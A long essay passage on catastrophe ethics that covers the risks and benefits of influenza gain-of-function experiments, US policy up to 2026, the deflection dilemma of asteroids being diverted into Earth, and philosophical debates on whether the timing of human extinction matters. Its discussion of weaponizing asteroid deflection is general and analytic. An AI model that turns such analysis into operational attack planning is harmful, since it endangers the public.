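The two factors of 100 matter most, and both depend on somebody noticing the accident. In incidents revealed in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and a dangerous bird flu virus out of high-containment laboratories without realizing it. Fouchier's cabinets and quarantine rules would not protect people in a building that received such a sample by mistake.

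But Fouchier is right that an average for all high-containment laboratories probably overstates the risk in his. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that a calculation should give some credit for extra precautions. Suppose that the infection rate is 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, roughly the highest rate consistent with a record of no virus infections. Suppose also that Fouchier's equipment and training cut this rate tenfold, that an infected worker is one-eighth as infectious as usual, and that the virus is half as well suited to humans. The chance of a pandemic is then between about 1 in 2.2 million and 1 in 180,000 per laboratory-year. With the same death tolls as before, the expected loss is between 9 and 9,000 lives, and the top of that range would still be a very large loss for one year of work in one laboratory.

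We can also trust a figure as low as Fouchier's only as far as we trust the calculation behind it. If there is a one in a thousand chance that he made a serious mistake and the true risk is 0.01% a year, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, some 3,000 times his highest estimate.

Fouchier added that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every thirty years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Like the asteroid test that Kent criticized, this reasoning fails unless the research reduces the natural risk. At that rate, the chance of a natural pandemic is about 3.3% a year. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, then on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures a year of work in one laboratory would have to prevent between 0.3% and 3% of a year's expected deaths from natural pandemics to offset the deaths it would be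 expected to cause. On Fouchier's figures, almost any benefit would be enough.

Knowledge from an experiment can also save lives long after the experiment ends, which helps Fouchier's case. But published results remain available to anyone who wants to recreate the virus, so part of the risk lasts just as long.

### What the experiments have been good for

Defenders of the research say that it helps officials recognize dangerous viruses in animals and prepare vaccines against them. In *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014), Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, many of whom worked at WHO influenza centers, defended the use of such experiments in preparing for pandemics and recommending viruses for vaccines. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried mutations identified in the ferret experiments, and using such markers to judge the threat from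 H7N9, another bird flu.

Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody knows whether the viruses that worried the CDC were more dangerous than others. The same mutation can have different effects in different viruses, and no one has ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before the pandemic began. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign, so officials who relied on that mutation might have focused on other viruses.

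Even a reliable marker helps only if somebody finds it in time. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, point out that governments reported over 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu between 2008 and 2013, involving more than 5 million birds. Scientists added only about 1,400 bird H5N1 sequences to the main American database in that period, and most were over eight months old when they became public. Governments also don't always act on a warning. Natural H7N9 had already infected people and could spread through the air between ferrets, but most live bird markets in China stayed open.

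The claim that this research helps develop vaccines is also doubtful. Developers have made many vaccines without knowing in detail how the virus spreads. A laboratory can explore only a few of the ways a virus might become transmissible, and the next pandemic strain may arise through a different one. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?*, concluded that the expected benefits had "yet to materialize". The ferret results had appeared five years earlier, so this was a fair criticism of claims that the work would be useful immediately, but basic research often takes longer than five years to produce benefits.

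Fouchier's argument that ferret viruses may be harmless to humans lowers the estimated risk of the research, but it also weakens his claim about the benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby imagine that one in four such viruses would be dangerous to people and that nobody can tell which. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the research would lead officials to pursue viruses with features that make them less dangerous to humans.

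The experiments proved that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread between mammals. This is probably the best example of something that scientists could prove conclusively only by making a dangerous virus. But some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the proof had changed anyone's preparations.

### The next best way of learning the same thing

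Suppose a dangerous experiment would, on average, save 10,000 lives by improving vaccines and cause 2,000 deaths through the risk of an escape. With a net gain of 8,000 lives, it is better than doing nothing. But if the same money and staff could save 9,000 lives through a program with no risk of an escape, the safe program is the better choice, because the experiment's improved vaccines would save only 1,000 more lives than the program, and the experiment would cause 2,000 deaths.

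Listing the benefits of a dangerous experiment therefore can't settle whether to do it, because those benefits must be compared with what safer research could offer. Lipsitch and Inglesby observe that funding agencies make such comparisons all the time, since they can pay for only some of the good proposals they receive. The chance of an unexpected discovery doesn't favor the dangerous experiment, because safe research can produce surprises too.

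Lipsitch and Galvani find a similar rule in the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. It requires that an experiment yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis, explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors accept that the code was written for research on human subjects but think the principle applies to other risky research. The people an escape would endanger have volunteered even less than a typical research subject, because the risk falls on everyone.

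They describe several safer kinds of research. Scientists can study single viral proteins or viruses that can't reproduce, model proteins on computers, and compare the genetic sequences of natural human and bird viruses. These methods are typically cheaper, so scientists can examine many more variants. If the aim is to save lives rather than understand transmission for its own sake, the alternatives also include faster vaccine production and a universal vaccine that would protect against many strains.

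Lipsitch and Galvani admit that scientists will eventually need whole viruses to understand transmission fully. They suggest working with seasonal strains, to which many people are already immune. That would reduce the harm from an escape, but it might not answer every question about H5N1.

Whether safer research can replace a dangerous experiment depends on how narrowly the question is defined. Only the dangerous experiment can show whether a particular H5N1 virus can become transmissible between ferrets, but there are many ways to work on reducing deaths from the next pandemic. In 2013, the US health department adopted rules that allowed funding for some of these experiments only if no safer method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the test to be whether a safer method could provide the same public health benefit. Their test is better because defenders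 of the experiments justify the risk as a way to prepare for pandemics.

### American policy since 2014

The first pause was voluntary. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the scientists behind the ferret experiments and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days. The pause lasted a year.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 active projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the government lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a framework for reviewing each proposal. A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

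On May 5, one day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also suspended funded research that might fall into this category. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The White House approved a replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

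The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that aims for, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better able to resist vaccines or drugs. A single independent body must review borderline projects and recommend whether to fund them. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

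One of the seven outcomes is recreating an extinct pathogen. Something close to that may have happened before 1977, although thawing a stored sample might not count as recreating it. The policy also allows a faster review, normally within 30 days, for borderline work that responds to a declared health emergency. If the swine flu scare did lead to the 1977 pandemic, reviewers most need to be careful with work that responds to an emergency.

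Reviewers will still have to judge how likely an escape is, and the policy gives no figure. It requires a risk-benefit assessment for each borderline project but doesn't mention comparing the project with safer ways of getting the same benefit, so the 2013 rule was better in that respect. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will weaken preparedness. Whether the restrictions do so depends largely on what the agencies fund instead.

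The rules were still being phased in at the end of 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the independent review body and until November 17 to send guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

The policy has limited reach outside federally funded research. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous projects that others pay for, but the government says it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organizations. It can only encourage other countries to stop. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby worried that the prestige of these experiments would attract less experienced laboratories around the world. An escape could become more likely if research the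 United States no longer funds moves to such laboratories.

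## Asteroid deflection and its misuse

Equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned of this in 1994, when some American weapons scientists wanted to defend the planet with nuclear explosives. Their warning appeared in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* and in a short *Nature* paper, *Dangers of asteroid deflection*. As with the virus experiments, preparing for a natural disaster might cause an artificial one. Later writers call this problem the deflection dilemma.

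### Near misses are much more common than impacts

A tiny change in speed, made years before impact, is enough to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth. Earth travels its own diameter every seven minutes, so an asteroid that reaches the crossing point slightly early or late will miss. Engineers could change the speed by exploding a nuclear device just above the asteroid's surface. The heat would vaporize a thin layer of rock, and the escaping vapor would push the asteroid in the opposite direction. Sagan and Ostro recommended using a series of small explosions and checking the orbit after each, because nobody could predict exactly how an asteroid would respond to one large blast.

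A similar push could delay a passing asteroid so that it hits Earth. An attacker would have many to choose from. A circle centered on Earth and reaching out to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disk, so almost every asteroid that comes closer than the Moon still misses. Sagan and Ostro expected astronomers to see thousands of near misses for each object about to hit.

Even very close passes far outnumber impacts. In April 2029 the asteroid Apophis will pass about 38,000 km from Earth's center. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) estimates that an asteroid more than about 400 meters across comes this close once every 4,600 years, and cites an earlier estimate of 7,500 years. The figures behind the earlier estimate imply about one impact every 200,000 years, or about 27 such passes per impact.

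Sagan and Ostro thought that diverting a passing asteroid into Earth would be harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but not by orders of magnitude. Astronomers then knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids a kilometer or more across, and perhaps one a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. If all of the estimated 2,000 were cataloged, an attacker might find a suitable one every five years. Their best candidate was 1991 OA, which could be diverted into Earth in 2070 with explosives totaling about 60 megatons, slightly more than the roughly 50-megaton yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

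### How rare misuse would have to be

In 1994 Sagan and Ostro put the odds against finding a dangerous large asteroid during the twenty-first century at about 5,000 to 1. They thought misuse of deflection technology was probably much more likely, but didn't estimate its probability.

Astronomers have since tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, and very probably all those above 10 km, and have found no large one that will hit Earth in the next hundred years. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports Ord's estimates of the remaining risk. The chance that an asteroid of 10 km or more, which might kill everyone, will hit within a century is about 1 in 150 million, or 1 in 15 billion per year.

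Suppose governments kept a deflection system permanently ready, and that it could stop every asteroid of that size. It would reduce the total risk only if the yearly chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact was below 1 in 15 billion. At that rate, less than one misuse would be expected in 15 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed, and nobody could show that a human institution was that reliable.

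The true limit is stricter, because a standing system adds protection only against impacts that a system built after the asteroid's discovery would not prevent. If the yearly chance of a natural impact is n, and a standing system is needed to prevent a share s of such impacts, the yearly chance of misuse must be below s × n. The table gives this limit for two values of s.

| Asteroids the system guards against | Limit if every case needs a standing system | Limit if one case in ten does |
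| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km or more, after the surveys | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 150 billion |
| 1 to 10 km, after the surveys | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 120 million |
| 1 to 10 km, before the surveys | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody seized the system, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that they then managed to hit Earth with an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across, the combined annual chance would be 1 in 100 million. That would be low enough if every natural asteroid threat required a standing system, but slightly too high if only one in ten did.

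The surveys made the limit about 24 times stricter for asteroids of 1 to 10 km. They showed that most of the large ones are not on course to hit Earth, which leaves much less risk for a defense to remove. The long-run average impact rate may also be lower than Ord assumed. His pre-survey figure implies about 7 impacts by asteroids of 10 km or more every billion years, while *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (Nesvorný and Roig, 2017) puts the rate at 0.5 to 1.

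The philosopher Joel Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, objects that people who dismiss the danger as too improbable have forgotten to multiply the probability by the size of the loss. That is a good reason to take asteroids seriously, but it doesn't help a standing system pass this test. A misused asteroid of the same size would cause the same loss, so the loss cancels out of the comparison.

### A slow and visible weapon

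Most later writers think Sagan and Ostro exaggerated the danger of deliberate misuse. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises philanthropists, gives the fullest reply in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. An asteroid can't be aimed at an army without endangering everyone else, and it can be used only once. It takes months or years to arrive, during which the war may end or the victim may deflect it. A 2002 RAND study concluded that countries with nuclear weapons might find asteroids "of only academic interest", since they already have faster and cheaper ways to destroy things.

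Founders Pledge also argues that making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making it miss, since an asteroid pushed in almost any direction will miss. How much harder depends on the asteroid. An attacker who can wait for a very close pass needs a much smaller push than one who has to use whatever asteroid is available.

In the 1960s the American writers Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed using a captured asteroid as a deterrent. According to Open Forum's *Planet wars*, they thought an attacker might escape retaliation because the victim could mistake the strike for a natural disaster. A strike with a large asteroid would be harder to disguise now, because astronomers would notice if a known object left its predicted path. Sagan and Ostro's catalog of possible weapons can therefore also be used to detect an attack, provided that countries share the data.

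These replies show that a sensible government would have little use for the weapon, but they are less relevant to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Founders Pledge answers that such a person would find a contagious virus much easier to make. That is probably right, and it matters for the calculation because a deflection system adds little danger if anyone willing to misuse it could do equal harm without it. But the added danger has to be less than about 1 in 12 million per year, and an argument about what attackers would prefer can't show that it is that low.

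In *The Precipice*, Ord considers a self-inflicted asteroid impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. His recommendations, listed on the EA Forum, include studying deflection, perhaps only by methods too imprecise to use as weapons. He suggests that nuclear explosions might qualify, since they could knock an asteroid off course without letting anyone choose which country it hit. This imprecision would discourage an army, but an attacker who wanted to cause a global disaster with a kilometer-wide asteroid wouldn't need to choose a country.

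In *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2023) agrees that countries on Earth have little reason to attack one another with large asteroids, because the damage to the climate would make an attack indirectly suicidal. He worries more about a future in which people have settled Mars and the asteroids. Settlers who no longer depended on Earth could bombard it without suffering the consequences, and asteroid mining would have made moving large rocks routine. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk might grow in that future, but expects such an advanced civilization to have better weapons.

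### Building the system only when there is a target

Sagan and Ostro proposed finding the asteroids first and developing a way to move them only if one turned out to be dangerous. They expected decades of warning, so waiting would have almost no downside, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer. Misuse is a state risk, so a system built for one asteroid and then dismantled would pose that risk for perhaps twenty years instead of thousands.

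Deudney writes that they wanted to delay even the surveys. But in the longer 1994 article, they called a proposed $300 million survey a reasonable precaution. Their main worry about it was that maps full of asteroid orbits might frighten the public into demanding a defense against threats that didn't exist.

Waiting works badly against comets from the outer solar system. Marks points out that astronomers might not see a 10 km comet until it was about as far from the Sun as Jupiter is, when it could be less than a year from reaching Earth. Nobody could design, build and test an interceptor in that time. He therefore wants nuclear devices ready for launch or already in space. He also doubts that waiting for safer technology would help, since anything powerful enough to stop a comet could probably do great harm.

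Sagan and Ostro knew about this gap but thought the remedy would be worse. Ord's figures suggest they were right. The chance that a comet will cause a global catastrophe is roughly 1 in 120,000 per century, and Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. If keeping nuclear devices ready for comets raised the risk from nuclear war by even 1%, it would add 1 in 100,000 per century, more than the whole danger from comets. Humanity would also probably survive most such impacts. Nobody knows whether a few extra devices would raise the risk of war by 1% or by nothing, but Marks would need to show that the increase was very small.

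Even a well-intentioned deflection can cause a conflict. Marks cites the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart, who pointed out that pushing an asteroid moves its predicted impact point gradually across the Earth's surface. If the United States tried to deflect an asteroid heading for its own territory and the attempt failed halfway, the asteroid might hit Moscow instead. Russia might threaten to retaliate before the mission launched.

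### The DART test

NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a small spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one. The collision changed the orbital period of Dimorphos by about 33 minutes, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026). *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from advances in finding and deflecting asteroids that people could prevent an impact with enough warning.

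DART had almost no potential for misuse on the scale Sagan and Ostro feared. A 10 km asteroid has roughly 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by only about 1/240,000 as much. A spacecraft like DART can't cause or prevent an extinction. Governments could develop it for smaller asteroids, which are much more common, without creating the power to divert the largest ones. Deudney regards DART as the first step toward far more powerful systems, so he thinks all the leading space powers should carry out such tests together.

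Accidents are possible even without a deflection system. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, discuss keyholes, small regions near Earth where gravity would bend a passing asteroid onto a path that hits Earth years later. Several lie near the route the asteroid Apophis will take in 2029. Apophis will almost certainly miss them, but a research spacecraft that crashed into it beforehand could conceivably knock it into one. They don't object to all missions to Apophis, but they want space agencies and companies to coordinate. The international advisory group for planning such missions represents 18 space agencies but can't forbid a mission. The UN Security Council could forbid one, unless a permanent member used its veto.

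### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across, on December 27, 2024. It was large enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity. When the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, as Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) describes. The estimate peaked at about 3% on February 18, 2025. Five days later, new observations had ruled out an impact on Earth.

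The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon then rose to about 4%. Debris from the Moon might have endangered astronauts and satellites, so engineers studied what they could do about it. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) found deflection impractical. The best time for a push was November 2028, which left about three years to prepare a mission. They found that a spacecraft launched between 2030 and 2032 could instead ram the asteroid and break it into small, scattered pieces, and that a nuclear device launched between late 2029 and late 2031 could do the same.

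They also considered whether a deflection might accidentally send the asteroid to Earth. In November 2028, a push of 0.22 centimeters per second would have been enough to avoid the Moon in the worst case. Reaching Earth would have taken about 21 centimeters per second, some 95 times as much. A push that strong is about six times the asteroid's likely escape velocity, so it would probably have shattered the asteroid first. This supports Founders Pledge's point about aiming, at least for a small asteroid that passes as far away as the Moon.

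No government had to choose between these missions. In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid twice more with the James Webb Space Telescope, and on March 5 NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 21,200 km. Better measurements removed both threats, and nobody had built anything that could move an asteroid. The public alarm that Sagan and Ostro feared didn't lead to a standing defense.

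If 2024 YR4 had been heading for Earth, waiting would have been riskier. Engineers would have had less than eight years from discovery to impact, and probably less than four before the best time to push it. But this is mainly a reason to find small asteroids sooner and track them for longer, which, unlike building a deflection system, gives no one the means to push an asteroid toward Earth. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) notes that such objects quickly become too faint for ground-based telescopes, so astronomers need space telescopes to keep measuring their orbits.

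## Whether it matters when humanity ends

Humanity will end eventually, whatever policies it adopts. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot for life long before then. People who had moved to other stars would eventually face the same problem there. Some philosophers have asked what difference it makes if humanity ends sooner.

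The survival test can't settle these questions because it works only over a limited period, such as a century. Over an unlimited period, the chance of survival is zero whatever anyone does. People's actions can then change only when humanity ends, as in Ord's models, and what happens before that.

The argument that the date doesn't matter goes roughly as follows.

1. Humanity will end at some time, whatever anyone does.
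2. Whenever it ends, some generation will suffer the harms of being the last.
3. An earlier end changes which generation suffers those harms, but not whether one does.
4. Therefore an earlier end is no worse from an impersonal standpoint.

The view that it doesn't matter when humanity ends does little to justify risking a catastrophe now to prevent extinction later. If the view is right, it also doesn't matter much whether a superintelligence ends humanity in 2080, so there is less reason to fight a war to stop that.

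### Lenman on dying young

The philosopher James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, defends a version of this argument. He claims that, since the evils of extinction will happen sometime, it makes "no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint when they happen. He does not think extinction would be desirable.

People often feel that humanity would die young if it ended soon. Lenman replies that today counts as humanity's childhood only if humanity lasts for many thousands more years, and that if it disappeared tomorrow, today would have been its old age. He thinks an early end could be tragic like a child's death only if history were heading toward some goal, and he assumes that few people still believe it is.

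But humanity could leave something important undone even if history has no single goal. *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that an early extinction would be unfortunate for this reason. For example, humanity might die out before it had ended poverty or learned whether life exists elsewhere. This is a reason for humanity to last until it has done these things, which may take a very long time but not forever.

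Lenman also thinks people's own attachments give them reasons to prefer that humanity end later. We want successors who will value our work and carry it on, much as many people want children, and a generation that learned it was the last would feel something like the grief of a couple who discover they are infertile. He considers the wish for successors reasonable and even admirable, but thinks other considerations can outweigh it, such as the prospect that the successors would suffer badly.

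Toby Handfield's *A good exit* supports Lenman on one point by comparing two possible histories of humanity. In one, a population the size of New York City's dies out fairly quickly. In the other, a population the size of the English town of Swindon lasts far longer. Both histories contain the same total number of people, with equally good lives. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, and he seems right that length has no value of its own. But a real catastrophe would not add earlier lives to replace the later ones it prevents, so humanity would lose those lives as well as the time.

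### The comparison with one person's death

No court excuses a murder on the grounds that the victim would have died eventually. According to Handfield, death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. A woman killed at 30 who would otherwise have lived to 80 loses 50 years. Her eventual death at 80 limits the loss to those years, but the loss is still great.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would cut short 8.2 billion lives. If people have about 40 years left on average, they would lose some 330 billion years of life in total. Lenman's argument doesn't reduce this loss, because it concerns whether extinction is bad beyond what it does to individuals. So even if he is right, his argument can't justify a nuclear war or a reckless launch of superintelligence.

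The comparison fails when we treat the species as the victim. The woman who dies at 30 would herself have enjoyed the next 50 years, but if humanity dies out in 2100, the people who would have lived in 2200 never exist, so it is hard to say who loses out from the early end. A species also has no normal lifespan. Handfield finds it plausible that Haydn's long life was better than Mozart's short one, even if they achieved equally much, but he finds nothing similar to say about a species.

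### The people who would never exist

The most direct reply to Lenman is that a later end allows more good lives, even if the last generation suffers the same harms whenever it lives. About 130 million children are now born each year. At that rate, if humanity ended a century earlier, 13 billion fewer people would live. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, the world would lose all the happiness those people would have had.

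The reply works only if it is a loss when a happy person never exists. The philosopher Jonathan Glover tested this with an imaginary pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives an example in which existing people each have a well-being of 10 if they all take the pill and 8 if many of them don't. If many don't, a great many later people also exist, each with a well-being of 10.

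Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst realistically possible outcome, thinks that taking the pill makes things worse. Since the pill benefits everyone who exists, he concludes that it must make things worse because of the people who will never exist. Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes, but she denies that his conclusion follows. She defends the view that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. This would explain why couples may choose not to have a happy child but should not have a miserable one.

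Roberts has found a gap in McMahan's argument, but while her view is easy to accept about one couple's decision not to have a third child, it is much harder to accept about the whole human future. The total view has difficulties too. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, reports the objection that a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. The sum of happiness therefore can't explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not.

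The total view also permits extinction if living people gain enough from it, as Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*. He thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents good lives, and that benefits to living people could make up for this loss. Suppose Glover's pill gave everyone another 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom used when he counted only existing people. Together, they would gain as many years of life as 1,400 years of history would contain at the present population. If those years were equally good, the total view would favor the pill as long as humanity would otherwise die out within 1,400 years. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, taking the pill would lose more than 99% of the total years of life.

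### Why living people need successors

An early end may also harm people who are alive beforehand, even if it kills none of them. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many of their activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, may not mind that a cure will come only after her death, but she would have little reason to continue if nobody would be alive to use it.

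Part of the horror in this case comes from the deaths of people we love. Scheffler removes that part by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which women have stopped having babies and the last generation is growing old. Nobody dies early, but he thinks people would plausibly still fall into apathy and despair. Yet we already know that everyone alive today will die, and no government treats this as an emergency. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

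He admits he is guessing how people would react, and he expects some things, such as friendship and relief from severe pain, to keep their importance. But his explanation of the harm doesn't depend only on despair. If a drug gave the cancer researcher a false belief that humanity would continue, she might return happily to her laboratory, but her work would still save almost nobody. An extinction that nobody foresaw could therefore remove much of the value of people's work without their knowing.

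Scheffler's account explains why an end soon after our deaths would be bad for us, but not why an end in the year five billion should matter. He discusses a scene in *Annie Hall* where a nine-year-old boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is so far away. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to last for a long time after us, though not forever. He isn't sure there is a reason for this, and he suspects that we can't think clearly about billions of years.

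A stricter version of Handfield's view would make every life worthless. If a generation's projects mattered only when its successors' projects also mattered, the last generation's projects would not matter, and so neither would those of any generation before it, including ours. Handfield avoids this by assuming that projects need to continue only for a substantial period. That is reasonable, since a bridge that people use for two centuries was worth building even if it then falls down.

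Lenman's claim that the harms of being last cancel out is weaker than it looks. Suppose the tenth generation would be the last unless it had children. If it has them, it escapes that misfortune and the eleventh generation suffers it instead. But the eleventh generation would not otherwise have existed, so its members are no worse off as long as their lives are worth living. Handfield notes that reasons based on benefits to particular people therefore always favor continuing.

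### When an earlier end might be better

Always adding one more generation could have terrible results if the later generations' lives were not worth living. Handfield describes the problem with a simple model in which the well-being of generation i is

w<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>(n),

where n is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods p<sub>i</sub> are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods s<sub>i</sub>(n) come from later generations carrying on its projects.

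Suppose a generation has a well-being of 5 from private goods alone, and having successors would raise it to 8. The successors would live in constant pain and hunger, with a well-being of −10, and would have been better off never existing. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. The parents have strong reasons of their own to continue the species, but an impartial observer would want them to stop.

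Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because every place where people could live will eventually become hostile to life. But one grim period isn't enough to make extinction better, because even if the next twenty generations were miserable, thousands of happy ones might follow. He says we can't rule this out even after the worst climate change or nuclear war, so his argument doesn't support hastening extinction now.

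This conclusion assumes that good lives make the world better. Handfield adopts that assumption because it makes his case hardest to defend, though he thinks more pessimistic views deserve more credence than they usually get. Someone who believes that nearly every additional life makes the world worse will think it is already time for humanity to end.

Handfield worries that people's attachment to their own projects will blind them to the right moment for humanity to end, and that recognizing it may take "great moral courage." Stopping too early seems more dangerous than stopping too late. A generation that continues for too long causes suffering, but its descendants can still decide to stop. If people wrongly conclude that the future is hopeless and all stop having children, nobody will be able to correct the error.

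### Minimizing suffering by destroying the world

Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should only try to minimize suffering. Critics say that since dead people don't suffer, a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version three years later.

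Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has similar implications. The theory would require someone to kill everyone if they could replace us with slightly happier beings, or if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

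Knutsson is right about that, but a person can reject both theories because both would permit the killing. He also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings, and compares killing to prevent suffering to a police officer shooting someone who is about to hurt others. But the officer shoots the attacker, while someone who destroyed the world would kill the people he meant to protect from suffering, most of whom want to live.

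Negative utilitarians can add that causing extinction would probably fail to end suffering, for example because creatures that suffer might evolve again. Others have changed the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases it on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it won't require an end to all sentient life.

### Having no children and killing everyone

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness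 of Human Extinction*, reply that possible people may have a claim to exist.

On Finneron-Burns's account, a war that kills everyone is plainly wrong, but if everyone freely decides not to have children, the only remaining complaints are psychological. The youngest people might also suffer in old age with nobody to look after them. On the total view, the loss of future people is the same in both cases if humanity ends at the same date, but the war is still worse because it also takes some 330 billion years of life from people already alive.

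This difference holds only if the decline is voluntary. A government that secretly put Glover's pill in the water supply would kill nobody, but it would take away a choice that many people care about more than almost anything else. Without compulsion, humanity is unlikely to die out this way, because people who want children will go on having them. A voluntary decline would also be slow. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and a population of 8.2 billion would take roughly a thousand years to die out, during which people could change their minds at almost any point.

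## Tiny chances of extinction and the limits on what they permit

On the total view, early extinction would prevent so many good lives that reducing its probability even slightly could justify very large losses. Bostrom estimated how large those losses could be in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Critics fear that someone will read his estimate as permission for mass murder.

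### The 2013 calculation

Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, which gives 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 100 million, lives on average. Bostrom described this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. He considered the figure conservative because it leaves out people who might live in space or as software.

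Almost all of this value depends on people who don't exist yet. Among the 8.2 billion people alive today, the same cut in risk saves 82 lives on average.

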